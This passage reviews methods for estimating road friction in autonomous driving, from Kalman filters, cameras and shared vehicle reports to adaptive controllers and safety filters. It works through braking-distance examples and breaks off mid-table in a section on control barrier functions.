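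Ojala compared eight such filters on one simulated drive over patches of different friction. Four estimated μ together with the car's motion, and the other four first estimated the tyre forces and then fitted μ to them. Without further precautions, the mean error was between 0.26 and 0.29. That is very poor for filters whose output had to lie between 0.1 and 1. If the true values were spread evenly over that range, always guessing 0.55 would give a mean error of 0.23.

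The filters' uncertainty estimates were also much too small. The true μ should lie within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time, but for the two-stage filters without precautions it did so only 8 or 9% of the time. A controller that used these uncertainty estimates to set its safety margin would make the margin far too small.

Much of the error comes from drift. In gentle driving, the gap between the tyre model and the measured forces is mostly noise, which the filter turns into changes in the estimated μ. Ojala's adaptive versions ignore a tyre until its slip is at least three standard deviations from zero, which cut the mean error to between 0.10 and 0.14. But an estimate that changes only when a tyre slips can stay at its asphalt value while the car rolls onto ice.

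The most accurate method in the comparison, with a mean error of 0.05, works on recorded data after the drive. It keeps only the moments when slip exceeded 15%, takes the five highest ratios of force to load in each 20-metre stretch, and fits a smooth curve through them. All these figures come from a deliberately aggressive drive with sharp braking and steering. Ojala expects lower accuracy from ordinary driving, because the tyres seldom reach their peak grip.

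*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* reports tests of a simpler method on a real 1/10-scale car. The method detects a slide when the car's measured speed or turning rate differs too much from the commanded value. It estimates μ as the highest acceleration recorded while the car was not sliding, divided by g. The researchers checked the estimates by pulling the car across each surface with a force gauge.

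The detector found all 148 slides in the data and raised two false alarms. Its detection times differed from the start of the slide seen on video by an average of 0.41 seconds on tile, 0.48 on cardboard and 0.58 on acrylic. Some of that difference may be labelling error, since a person judged the start of each slide by eye. A full-size car at 28 m/s would travel 11 to 16 metres in 0.41 to 0.58 seconds.

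The mean error in μ was 0.04 on tile, 0.12 on cardboard and 0.14 on acrylic. On all three surfaces the average estimate was too high, by 2 to 4%. This is probably because the method picks out the highest reading, so sensor noise tends to push the estimate upward, which is the dangerous direction. The estimate also can't fall during a drive unless the car restarts it on each new surface.

### Cameras and reports from other vehicles

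Filters respond to a new surface only after it has disturbed the vehicle's motion. A camera can see the surface before the tyres reach it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing*, trained a small neural network on a collection of more than a million road images. For each image, the network gives a probability pᵢ for every type of surface i. The friction estimate is the weighted average

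μ̂ = Σ pᵢμᵢ

where μᵢ is a standard value for that surface. The root-mean-square error was 0.10, compared with 0.31 and 0.43 for two larger networks. Each image took about 6 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, in which time a car at 28 m/s moves 17 centimetres.

The dataset labels images by surface type and friction level, so the error was probably measured against standard friction values rather than braking tests. Wu and colleagues also tested the system in a driving simulator, but they set the road's friction to match its picture. The test therefore excluded the case drivers fear most, in which ice looks like wet asphalt. If the network gives equal weight to asphalt, with a friction of 0.8, and ice, with a friction of 0.1, its weighted average is 0.45, which is wrong for both.

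For these reasons, Wu and colleagues use the camera's friction estimate only as the starting point for fitting a tyre model to 30 seconds of driving data. In one simulated test, starting from the camera's estimate of 0.80 instead of a default guess of 0.51 reduced the number of iterations the fit needed from seven to two.

Other vehicles can also provide information about the road ahead. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (Langstrand and Rabi, 2023) describes a system for bends on winter roads. As each car drives through the bend, it estimates how far it slides sideways and how much its turning rate differs from what the steering should produce. It sends a short summary to a roadside unit, which uses a learned model to estimate μ. The unit then takes the median of the estimates from recent vehicles.

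In simulations with one type of car, the learned model's root-mean-square error was below 5%. With at least fifty recent vehicles, the largest error of the combined estimate was about 10%. In extreme manoeuvres absent from the training data, errors were about ten times as large as in normal driving. Langstrand and Rabi leave out straight roads, including bridges, which can ice over.

Tyre wear adds uncertainty that more reports don't remove. Langstrand and Rabi put the grip of a badly worn tyre at 80% of a new one's, so the system reports a range from 0.8μ to μ, where μ is the value for new tyres. A conservative controller would have to use the lower end unless it had information on the wear of its own tyres.

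Shared reports can also go out of date. The design assumes that friction changes little over an hour, the suggested period for collecting reports. If traffic is steady and a bend freezes suddenly, the median will reflect the old surface for the next half hour, because most reports from the past hour will predate the ice. On a road with ten cars an hour, it takes five hours to collect fifty reports.

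### What the errors mean for braking

The 50-metre example gives these errors a common scale. With μ̂ now standing for the car's own estimate, the formula for its impact speed can be written as

v_hit = √(2(μ̂ − μ)gd)

so the impact speed depends only on how much the estimate exceeds μ, whatever the value of μ itself. The last column below assumes that the estimate is too high by the typical error.

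| Source of the estimate | Typical error in μ | When it is available | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Kalman filters (simulation) | 0.26–0.29 | Throughout the drive | 57–61 km/h |
| Adaptive Kalman filters (simulation) | 0.10–0.14 | After a tyre slips | 36–42 km/h |
| Map from a recorded drive (simulation) | 0.05 | For later vehicles | 25 km/h |
| Slip detector (1/10-scale car) | 0.04–0.14 | After a slide begins | 23–42 km/h |
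| Camera (road images) | 0.10 | Before the tyres reach the surface | 36 km/h |
| Shared reports (simulation) | Up to 0.04 at μ = 0.8 | After other vehicles have passed | Up to 23 km/h |

The tests used different vehicles and surfaces, so small differences between the rows mean little. Even the smallest of these errors would cause a serious collision if the controller used the estimate without a safety margin.

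### Probing the road on purpose

A car that can drive one axle while braking the other can load its tyres without changing speed. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at a steady 20 m/s drives its rear wheels with 1,500 newtons and brakes its front wheels with the same force. The two forces cancel, but the tyres on both axles slip. Each axle carries about 7,360 newtons, so these forces use 25% of the available grip when the friction coefficient μ is 0.8 and 68% when it is 0.3.

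The driven wheels turn slightly too fast for the car's speed and the braked wheels slightly too slowly. If the same tyre formula applies lengthwise, with an initial slope of 30 as on the dry Burckhardt curve, their treads differ in speed by 0.30 m/s on the dry road and 0.38 m/s on the slippery one. The 0.08 m/s difference between the two roads is about 3.5 times the noise of a single comparison between wheel-speed sensors like those in Ojala's simulation. The car doesn't need to know its exact speed over the ground, whereas needing that speed is a weak point of the slip-slope method. It can also compare wheel speeds before and during the probe, so that unequal tyre sizes don't distort the result.

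The 1,500-newton probe turns 30 kilowatts into heat, and at μ = 0.3 it leaves 73% of the grip for cornering. If μ is 0.1, each axle can supply only 736 newtons, so the probe makes both axles slide. A 500-newton probe is safe even there, but it shrinks the gap in wheel speed between μ = 0.8 and μ = 0.3 from 0.08 to 0.005 m/s, well below the noise of one reading. The lowest friction the car has to allow for therefore limits how hard it can probe, and so how well it can tell other roads apart.

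Engineers can avoid part of this problem by probing in a safe place before the demanding drive. Davydov, Djeumou and colleagues (2024), in *First, Learn What You Don’t Know*, did so with a full-size Toyota Supra that had to drift. The controller was an MPC with a partly learned dynamics model, not a learned policy. The model predicts the next state as

bicycle model + θᵀφ(z) + noise

where z contains the car's motion and commands, φ is a neural network trained in advance, and θ is a short list of weights that the car updates from new data. Because the prediction is linear in θ, a standard formula gives both the best weights and their remaining uncertainty after every measurement.

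The car learns more from trying a manoeuvre when the model's prediction for it is more uncertain. Suppose the variance of that prediction is s times the noise variance. One measurement of the manoeuvre reduces s to s/(1 + s), so an s of 9 falls to 0.9, but an s of 0.1 falls only to about 0.09. Davydov and colleagues therefore plan runs that are as informative as possible within safety constraints, and use the data to update the model before the car attempts a drift.

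On the Supra, adapting the model during the drift was not always enough, because starting a drift requires an accurate model from the first moment. The car drifted reliably with data from the earlier runs, but without them it could stray far from its path or spin out. Those runs did not need to include drifting to be useful, so a car can learn about an unstable manoeuvre from safer ones. But the data describe only the car and the surface it practised on, so the car can't use them to detect a patch of ice on another road.

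### Evidence before commitment

How much a vehicle can safely learn also has a theoretical limit. Saligrama studies controllers that must be safe under every model they have not ruled out, and compares them with an "oracle", a controller that knows the true model from the start. The difference in their total reward is the regret. The argument applies to any controller, learned or not. For a road that may be good or bad, it runs as follows:

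1. Over T rounds, the probability of any accident must be at most η, whichever road it is.
2. The controller commits when it first takes an action that would leave no safe way to continue on the bad road. In the 50-metre example with a possible μ of 0.3, approaching faster than 17.2 m/s is a commitment.
3. Committing on the bad road causes an accident, so the probability of doing so there can be at most η.
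4. On the good road, the controller has to commit if it is to match the oracle. To do so reliably there, yet with a probability of at most η on the bad road, it needs about log(1/η) units of evidence.
5. This evidence has to arrive before the commitment. What the committing action itself reveals comes too late.

Formally, evidence is the KL divergence between what the controller would observe on the two roads. It is measured in nats, since the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Saligrama sets η = 1/T², so the required evidence is 2 log T, or 13.8 nats for a thousand rounds and 27.6 for a million.

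If I is the most evidence a safe controller can collect before committing, the probability that it never commits on the good road is at least

½e^(−I) − η

The consequences are severe when informative actions use up a fixed safety margin. Saligrama's example is a device that may be healthy or worn. A command of size u earns a reward of u, but on a worn device it also uses θu² of a fixed heat budget d₀. The controller observes θu with noise of standard deviation σ, where θ is zero for a healthy device. Evidence and heat both grow with u², so the total evidence available before the budget runs out is

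θd₀ / (2σ²)

however long the controller waits. Splitting the budget into many small tests doesn't help.

With θ = 1, σ = 1 and d₀ = 2, the limit on evidence is 1 nat. On a healthy device, a safe controller then has at least an 18% chance of never committing. If commands can be at most 1, its expected reward over 1,000 rounds is at least 176 below the oracle's. The required evidence grows like 2 log T while the available evidence stays at 1 nat, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

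Either of two changes to the example removes the obstacle. If the device cools enough to restore 0.1 units of budget per round, the evidence can reach 13.8 nats after about 256 rounds. If a sensor reads the remaining budget directly, it keeps providing evidence after the tests have stopped.

A car that approaches a hazard once has limited evidence for a different reason, because it can take only so many readings before its last safe braking point. Saligrama bounds the evidence in such cases by the number of readings times the most that one reading can provide. For the tyre in the first table, with an accelerometer noise of 0.2 m/s², a reading at a slip angle of 0.2° provides 0.002 nats, so collecting 13.8 nats takes about 6,900 readings. At a hundred readings a second and 28 m/s, the car travels 1.9 km while collecting them. At 0.5°, it needs 53 metres. At 1°, it needs only 4 metres, but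 reaching that angle uses more than half the slippery road's grip. These distances assume a perfectly known slip angle and independent noise, so real ones would be longer.

### Why repeated braking can succeed

Braking from a safe speed doesn't use up a margin in this way. The action that keeps the car safe also measures the grip, and afterwards the car can return to the start and do it again. Saligrama proves that a safe controller can then approach the oracle's performance, provided that the following hold:

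- The braking ability θ is the same in every trial, and the trials don't change it.
- Every sufficiently cautious trial is safe and ends in a state from which the next can start.
- The reward lost through caution shrinks as the estimate improves.

The controller sets its speed by the lower confidence bound described earlier, not by the plain average. After t stops, the bound's margin is of order √(log T / t), and the speed lost to caution shrinks with it. Summed over T approaches, the regret is of order

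√(T log T)

The average loss per approach therefore tends to zero. Increasing the number of approaches from 50 to 5,000 multiplies this expression by only about 15. In the 50-metre example, a controller that always assumed μ = 0.3 on the dry road would lose 10.9 m/s on every approach.

### A road with patches of ice

Patches of ice break the assumption that θ is constant, and more data can then increase the danger. Suppose a car has made 100 full stops on dry road with μ = 0.8. With the margin of about 19% that Saligrama's bound requires, it approaches the next obstacle at 25.2 m/s. If the last 50 metres are icy, with μ = 0.3, the car hits the obstacle at 18.5 m/s (67 km/h). Further stops on dry road shrink the margin, so the car approaches faster and the impact speed rises toward 80 km/h.

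A long run of dry stops is also weak evidence that ice is absent. If each stop independently has a 1% chance of being on ice, a car has a 37% chance of making 100 stops without meeting any. To show with 95% confidence that ice affects fewer than one stop in a million, the car would need to make about three million stops without meeting ice.

The proof's reset assumption also fails for a real car, which moves on to a different stretch of road instead of starting the next trial on the same surface. At 28 m/s, the car crosses a 20-metre patch of ice in 0.7 seconds. With a delay like that of the small car's slip detector, it would have between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds left on the ice after detecting the ice, which is too short for even one stop. Saligrama limits the result accordingly and notes that changing environments and trials without a reset need further arguments.

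Even on a uniform road, the trials can change the grip they are meant to measure. Friction varies significantly with tyre temperature, as Kobayashi, Weber and Gerdes (2024) point out in *Trajectory Planning Using Tire Thermodynamics for Automated Drifting*. Repeated hard stops heat the tyres, so the tenth stop may not measure the grip the car will have after an hour of gentle driving.

On a patchy road, the most useful evidence comes from sources that don't use any grip, such as cameras and reports from other vehicles, but their errors tend to repeat. Suppose a camera mistakes one icy patch in a thousand for wet asphalt and makes the same mistake in every frame. A thousand frames that show "wet asphalt" then provide at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of evidence against ice, which is half of what a risk of one in a million requires. A second source could supply the rest only if it fails for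 different reasons than the camera does. One example is a report from a car that crossed the same spot a few minutes earlier.

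## Policies and controllers that adapt during the drive

A policy that responds the same way on every road must either treat every road as slippery or risk crashing on ice. An adaptive policy or controller changes its behaviour as it receives information about grip. Some designs update only a few numbers, such as an estimate of the friction coefficient μ. Others switch to a different dynamics model or keep training the policy during the drive.

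### Giving the policy a friction value

The simplest adaptive design extends domain randomization by giving the policy the friction coefficient μ that the simulator draws for each training episode. The policy becomes π(a|s, μ), where s is the car's state. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so the policy adapts to friction only through its μ input. In the 50-metre example, such a policy can approach at 28.0 m/s when the input is 0.8 and at 17.2 m/s when it is 0.3.

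On a real road, the policy's friction input, μ, has to come from an estimator. A policy that always received the exact μ in training is not trained to leave a margin for estimation errors. Engineers can add errors like the real estimator's to the simulated input so that the policy learns to leave one.

Zhu and colleagues tested a friction-aware policy in SceneFactory, their traffic simulator. The policy received the road surface type and water depth, and 10% of its training worlds were wet. They compared it with the friction-blind policy described earlier, which trained only on dry asphalt. Both drove 624 cars through 64 new road scenes.

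| Surface | Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Average peak of the deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Friction-aware | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² |
| Dry | Friction-blind | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² |
| Wet | Friction-aware | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² |
| Wet | Friction-blind | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² |

Zhu and colleagues call the equal success rates a negative result, which they attribute to the small share of wet training worlds and a coarse measure of success. The wet road was also only slightly slippery. Its μ was 0.86, compared with an effective 1.0 on the dry road. The dry tyre's own μ was 1.1, but the simulator uses the lower of the tyre's and the ground's values.

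The last column gives the v²/(2d) measure described earlier, which is the braking a car would need to avoid its neighbour, not the braking it applies. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the required braking is 2.5 m/s² with a gap of 5 metres and 50 m/s² with a gap of 25 centimetres, but a tyre with μ = 0.86 can deliver only 8.4 m/s². The measure has no upper limit as the gap shrinks, and collisions did not end an episode in these tests, so a few near-contacts can dominate the average.

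The friction-aware policy's lower figure on the wet road means closing 31% more slowly at the same gap, or keeping twice the gap at the same closing speed. Zhu and colleagues interpret the lower figure as gentler braking on a surface with less grip. But the policy also had the lower figure on the dry road, and the two policies differed in their training roads as well as their inputs. The experiment didn't include a policy trained on the same wet roads without the friction input, so it can't show which difference mattered.

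In simulated heavy rain, both policies reached their goal only about 8% of the time. The friction coefficient μ was 0.001, which is too low for any driving policy to control the car well.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) draws a friction value μ between 0.7 and 1.3 for each simulated car and hides it from the policy. The researchers added this limit on grip because their cars had been taking sharp curves at impossible speeds. The policy can adapt to μ only by inferring it from how the car responds.

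### Inferring friction from recent motion

The usual pattern for such inference is rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, introduced for a four-legged robot. It combines a base policy with an adaptation module. *TMA* (2026) applies the pattern to a humanoid robot that handles knobs, in three stages:

1. In simulation, a first network receives eight hidden parameters, including sliding friction, and compresses them into a short list of numbers, z. The policy trains with z as an extra input.
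2. The engineers freeze the policy and the first network. A second network learns to reproduce z from the last 100 observations, which cover about two seconds. Its training data come from runs in which the policy already uses its estimates, so they include the consequences of its errors.
3. On the real robot, the second network replaces the first and keeps updating z.

Kumar and colleagues trained their robot entirely in simulation, and it then walked on slippery, rocky and soft real ground without any change to its network weights.

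A walking robot pushes against the ground at every step, so its recent motion usually contains evidence about friction, but a car on a straight road may produce almost none for minutes. If the second network was trained to minimise squared error, its best output during that time is the average of z over all the roads that fit the car's recent motion.

Suppose z is just μ, which is 0.8 on 90% of roads and 0.3 on the rest, which are icy. After gentle driving, the estimate is the average, 0.75. The policy therefore approaches the obstacle at 27.1 m/s, and on ice the car hits it at 21.0 m/s (76 km/h). This is certainty equivalence again, since the policy treats the estimate as the true value. The base policy can't compensate for the error in the estimate, because it trained with the exact z and never had to act under uncertainty.

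Engineers can instead train a policy with memory directly on roads with random friction, without giving it the friction values. Misjudging the friction then lowers the policy's return, so it can learn to test the surface or to slow down when the friction is uncertain.

### Planning with a belief about friction

The best policy of this kind is the solution to a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the belief about μ is part of the state. A belief b is a probability distribution over the possible values of μ. After an action a leads from state s to state s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

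b′(μ) ∝ b(μ) · P_μ(s′|s,a)

The best policy satisfies a Bellman equation for the enlarged state:

V(s,b) = max over a of E[ r + γV(s′,b′) ]

The average covers the values of μ in the belief and the next states each could produce. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* that the solution best balances earning reward now with learning about the system.

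An action can therefore be worthwhile only because it changes the belief. Take the two-speed example with ice on 10% of roads and a crash penalty of C. The slow approach earns 17.2, and the fast one averages 25.2 − 0.1C. Suppose the car can first brake hard for a moment, well before the obstacle, which costs c in lost reward and reveals the surface. It can then choose the right speed, and its average reward is

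0.9 × 28.0 + 0.1 × 17.2 − c = 26.9 − c

With C = 500, probing is the best plan for any cost c up to 9.7. Maximising V produces the probe, so nobody has to program it.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with an example that has two possible models, four actions and two moves. Two of the actions reveal the true model. One of these gives a low reward that is about the same under both models, while the other gives a higher average reward that varies greatly. The other two actions reveal less, and each gives the best reward under one of the models. A planner can use its first move to find out which model is true and its second to take the best action for that model.

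Exact planning is far too slow for driving. The algorithm of Sharma and colleagues simulates every possible sequence of actions. Their largest example, with three actions and four steps, has 81 sequences. A car that chooses among three actions ten times a second would have about 7 × 10²³ sequences for a five-second stop. Training a policy with memory on random friction values is a practical approximation. The training distribution p(μ) then serves as the prior, the belief about friction that the policy starts from.

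### When the prior gives ice almost no weight

If ice has a prior probability of q, probing improves on the fast approach by

q(17.2 + C) − c

With C = 500, the first term is 51.7 for q = 10%, 5.2 for q = 1% and 0.0005 for q = one in a million. In the last case, probing isn't worthwhile if it carries even a tiny penalty. The policy therefore approaches at 28.0 m/s without testing the road and crashes whenever there is ice. This behaviour is optimal for the policy's prior, which may be wrong.

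Hard braking would correct the belief quickly, because one accelerometer reading with noise of 0.2 m/s² then provides about 300 nats of evidence. Overcoming prior odds of a million to one takes only 13.8 nats. But if the car first brakes hard for the obstacle itself, this evidence arrives too late. Friction values outside the training range are a worse case, because their prior is exactly zero and Bayes' rule keeps it there whatever the car measures.

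Sharma and colleagues protect against a wrong prior by letting an adversary reweight it before the episode. The policy maximises its return under the worst permitted reweighting and still updates its belief as it acts. Ordinary worst-case planning lacks this benefit because, as they point out, its objective doesn't change when evidence only shifts probability between models in the uncertainty set.

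The method was tested on the four-action problem and on a simulated patient with 15 possible responses to treatment, but not on a vehicle. CVaR limited the adversary. In the patient example, CVaR at 20% reduced reward somewhat under the assumed prior but made the result depend much less on that prior. CVaR at 60% improved robustness with little loss of reward.

This protection does not extend to events with almost no prior weight. CVaR at 10% can raise the weight of ice at most tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000. For ice to reach the 39% weight at which the slow approach is better even without a crash penalty, the CVaR fraction would have to shrink from 10% to about 0.0003%, which is nearly worst-case planning. The engineer therefore still has to include extra ice in training.

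### Adaptive controllers on slippery tracks

Some model-based controllers already adapt within a fraction of a second, at least in simulation, so they set a demanding standard for learned policies. AL-Sunni, Almubarak and colleagues (2025), in *LLA-MPC*, store a bank of 20,000 single-track models with different, randomly chosen tyre parameters. Every 0.02 seconds, each model j predicts the car's present state from the previous state x and command u. The controller adds up the model's squared errors over the past 0.2 seconds:

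E_j = Σ ‖x_k − f_j(x_{k−1}, u_{k−1})‖²

The controller plans with the model that has the smallest total. It also estimates μ by dividing that model's peak tyre forces by the car's weight. It then smooths the estimate and uses it to pick a speed profile from a stored library.

AL-Sunni and colleagues tested LLA-MPC on simulated 1:43-scale cars, with a sudden 40% drop in friction during or after the first of three laps. They compared it with APACRace, an earlier adaptive controller, and with an oracle that received every friction change immediately. The table gives the time spent outside the track, averaged over ten runs.

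| Track | Time of the drop | Oracle | LLA-MPC | APACRace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHZ | After lap 1 | 0.72 s | 0.65 s | 2.12 s |
| ETHZMobil | After lap 1 | 0.45 s | 0.44 s | 3.10 s |
| ETHZ | During lap 1 | 0.48 s | 0.48 s | Did not finish |
| ETHZMobil | During lap 1 | 0.24 s | 0.27 s | 2.34 s |

LLA-MPC's average lap times were within about 2% of the oracle's. APACRace failed when friction dropped early because it has to collect data before it can adapt.

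The bank covers the possible parameter values sparsely, because each model has eight adjustable parameters and an even grid of 20,000 models would contain only three or four values of each. In one test with gradually falling friction, halving the bank increased the time off the track from 0.64 to 2.42 seconds. If no model in the bank resembles the road, the controller still selects the least bad one.

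*AD-MPCC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fits the tyre parameters directly, using data from the last five time steps (a quarter of a second in total) and giving the newest data the most weight. A learned model also adjusts the controller's objective by setting how strongly to favour progress over staying near the centre line.

In simulation, four versions of the controller each attempted one lap with a full-scale race car. The friction coefficient varied between 0.7 and 1.2.

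| What the controller updated | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Crashed |
| Tyre parameters | Crashed |
| Objective | Crashed |
| Tyre parameters and objective | Finished in 74.9 s |

All three crashes happened on the first slippery stretch, where μ was 0.75. Updating the tyre model alone was therefore not enough to prevent a crash on this track, whereas Zhou and colleagues' adaptive controller avoided one on theirs by updating only μ. One reason may be that Nguyen and colleagues' estimator reacted too weakly. Its peak parameter for the rear tyres fell only about 6% below the nominal value, although the surface had 38% less grip, possibly because the fit penalises departures from the nominal values. One lap per controller is too few to tell how reliably the full version succeeds.

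### One learned model for asphalt and ice

The model bank and the direct fit both rely on a tyre formula that an engineer chose. In 2019, Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford University replaced the formula with a neural network that predicts a car's motion from a short history of its states and commands. The network's weights stay fixed, but its predictions change when the surface changes because the history changes with it.

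Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* describes a neural network controller trained on data from a California racetrack, an icy test track near the Arctic Circle and 200,000 trajectories computed from physics. On the racetrack, a full-size Volkswagen GTI drove about as well with the network as with a physics-based controller, although the network received no friction value. The network did better than the physics-based controller on mixed surfaces, but only in simulated tests.

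Spielberg (2022) shows in *IROS 2022 Spielberg Invited Talk* that the physics model predicted worst on the combined data from both surfaces, where it used averaged parameters.

Spielberg (2021), in *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling*, used the network as the dynamics model in an MPC. This controller performed as well as or better than an MPC whose physics model was tuned to the particular track. But the network makes its predictions with complete certainty even where it has no training data, as on an unfamiliar road. Spielberg therefore trained another network to estimate the uncertainty of the dynamics model, so that the controller could avoid manoeuvres for which the predictions were unreliable.

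A car's recent motion identifies the surface only if the tyres have worked hard enough. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) demonstrates this with a controller that stores recorded drives instead of a dynamics model. To predict the next second, the controller blends recorded segments whose beginnings resemble the car's recent motion. The table gives the median error in predicted position in simulation.

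| True μ | Recordings from the same surface | Recordings from both surfaces | Recordings from the other surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 cm | 18.8 cm | 42.5 cm |
| 1.1 | 23.6 cm | 24.6 cm | 51.7 cm |

When the controller had recordings from both surfaces, it favoured those from the current surface in corners. It could not tell the surfaces apart on straights, but the choice of recordings hardly affected the prediction there. The largest errors came at the start of manoeuvres and just after the friction changed, when the car's recent motion did not yet reflect the new surface.

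The blend was less accurate on the slippery surface. Where friction mattered most, its predictions corresponded to a μ of 0.77 when the true value was 0.5, and to 0.96 when the true value was 1.1. In the 50-metre example, overestimating μ by 0.27 leads to a collision at 59 km/h.

Beerwerth and colleagues also drove physical 1:18-scale cars with two sets of tyres. Blending recordings from both sets changed the median distance from the planned path by at most 0.2 centimetres compared with using only those from the correct set. The tyres stayed the same throughout each run, so these tests did not include a sudden change of grip.

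### Continued training on the physical car

A policy can also adapt by changing its weights. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) trained policies on a physical 1/10-scale car without a simulator. The car first practised on four tracks with resin or asphalt floors. It then had 15 minutes on a fifth track, whose polished concrete floor had 30 to 39% less friction.

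To preserve old experience, Siegert and colleagues started fine-tuning with 5,000 varied samples from the earlier tracks. Without these samples, the car soon drove as badly as it had early in training. To preserve the ability to learn, they also used continual backpropagation, which resets neurons that contribute little. In simulation, policies trained this way improved their lap times by 0.59 seconds between the fifth and fifteenth minutes of fine-tuning, compared with 0.28 seconds for ordinary training.

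| Controller on the physical car | Average lap on the new floor |
|---|---|
| Learned policy, 15 minutes of fine-tuning | 10.44 s |
| Learned policy, about 50 minutes from scratch | 10.62 s |
| MAP, a classical racing controller | 10.97 s |
| MPC | 11.50 s |

One of three fine-tuned policies matched MAP after five minutes, and all three beat it after fifteen. In a separate attempt, none of the policies trained in a simulator with a closely fitted tyre model worked on the physical car.

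The policies also had help with the new floor, because the researchers identified a tyre model before training on each floor and gave the policies tyre forces calculated from it. A person supervised the car and could stop it by releasing a button, and each stop reduced the policy's reward. Fifteen minutes is about 86 laps, so this method can tune a car for a new surface but is too slow to adapt to a patch of ice that the car crosses once.

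Human drivers can adapt much faster than adaptive controllers over repeated laps. In *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (2026), a driver new to both the car and the track competed against a driverless student racing car that adjusted its speed as it drove, on a track with three types of asphalt. Their first-lap times were similar, but the driver reached his best time around lap 3, while the driverless car was still about 3 seconds slower on its last lap. The researchers credit the driver's experience in anticipating grip and his greater ability to recover after overestimating it.

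### Adaptation after the first slip

Every method that learns from the car's motion needs some data from the new surface. The table shows how far a car travels at 28 m/s before each method's window contains only data from the new surface. For continued training, it shows the distance covered during fine-tuning.

| Method | Time | Distance at 28 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Model bank of AL-Sunni and colleagues | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
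| Direct fit of Nguyen and colleagues | 0.25 s | 7 m |
| Recorded drives of Beerwerth and colleagues, simulated track | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| Adaptation network in *TMA* | 2 s | 56 m |
| Continued training by Siegert and colleagues | 15 min | 25 km |

The newest data can change an estimate before the window has fully refreshed, so the shorter delays may be even shorter in practice. But the data become useful only when the tyres work hard enough to reveal how slippery the surface is. In the 50-metre example, a car that first brakes hard at the last safe point for a dry road gets these data too late. It needs 133 metres to stop on ice, so with a delay of 0.2 seconds it must encounter the first evidence of ice at least 139 metres before the obstacle, 89 metres before it would normally brake.

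Adapting quickly is also not enough if a car enters a bend of 100 m radius at 28 m/s and μ is 0.3 instead of 0.8. After 0.2 seconds, the car is only about 10 centimetres off its path. But it can take the bend at no more than 17.2 m/s, and slowing to that speed takes 83 metres of full braking. If it brakes in a straight line, it ends up about 30 metres outside the bend.

The racing controllers cope partly because their tests are more forgiving. A 40% drop in friction lowers the highest cornering speed by only 23%, and racing loads the tyres in every corner, which constantly provides evidence about grip. Gentle driving doesn't provide this evidence, so sensor noise can determine which model is selected from a bank of models.

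A fitted model falls back on its nominal values when the data contain little information. Nguyen and colleagues took their nominal values from a surface with μ = 1.2, so after a long stretch of gentle driving their controller would predict high grip at the next corner. Engineers could choose nominal values for ice instead, but after every gentle stretch the car would then drive slowly until the tyre data showed that the road had more grip.

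## Safety filters that correct a policy's actions

An adaptive policy can still drive too fast if evidence about grip arrives late, and its network contains no rule against this. Engineers can put such a rule in a safety filter, a separate component between the policy and the vehicle. The filter uses a dynamics model to predict where the policy's proposed action leads. It replaces unsafe actions and passes the rest on unchanged.

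A filter can be much simpler than the policy it checks. An engineer can write a braking model in a few lines and check it by hand, whereas a large neural network is hard to verify. The same filter can also work with many policies. It needs a friction value, but unlike a policy trained for the worst case, it can use a new value without retraining.

Ahn (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, planned a safety filter for the MRZR, a military off-road vehicle. A policy trained under safety constraints would propose actions, and a formally verified monitor would replace unsafe ones with a fallback. The thesis reports tests of the policy only, in simulation and on a 1/10-scale car. Ahn left experiments with the monitor to future work and withheld the MRZR results for legal reasons.

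In the hardest simulated task, the small car had to drive round a circle of 1 m radius as fast as possible while staying within 5 cm of it. The policy trained under this constraint violated it far less often than an ordinary policy, and it learned to drift. When the policy drove the physical car, the car strayed well off the circle. Ahn suspected that inaccurate simulator parameters, including friction, were the cause. A monitor that used the same friction value would have had the same error.

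### Predictive filters

A predictive safety filter changes the policy's action as little as possible while a safe continuation still exists. At every step it solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_policy‖²

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ; μ̂), xᵢ ∈ X and x_N ∈ X_end

Here u₀ to u_N₋₁ are the planned actions, the xᵢ are the states that the model f predicts, and X is the set of allowed states, such as those on the road. X_end contains states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. As in MPC, the vehicle carries out only u₀ before the filter plans again. When a car approaches a wall, for example, the filter leaves the policy's action unchanged as long as full braking from the next step onward would still stop the car in time.

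The condition on the last state matters when the plan is short. At 28 m/s and μ = 0.8, a car needs 3.6 seconds and 50 metres to stop. Without the condition, a filter that looks one second ahead predicts no collision until a wall is 28 metres away, which is too close for the car to stop.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter accepts an action only if

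dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. If h starts positive, it can never drop below h(0)·e^(−αt), so the vehicle stays safe.

For the car and the wall, let D be the remaining distance, v the speed and u the braking deceleration. A natural choice for h is the distance that would be left after a full stop:

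h = D − v²/(2μ̂g)

Since D shrinks at the rate v and v shrinks at the rate u,

dh/dt = −v + vu/(μ̂g)

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the least braking the filter accepts:

u ≥ μ̂g(1 − αh/v)

The table shows the result for a car travelling at 20 m/s, with μ̂ = 0.8 and α = 1 per second.

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Least braking |
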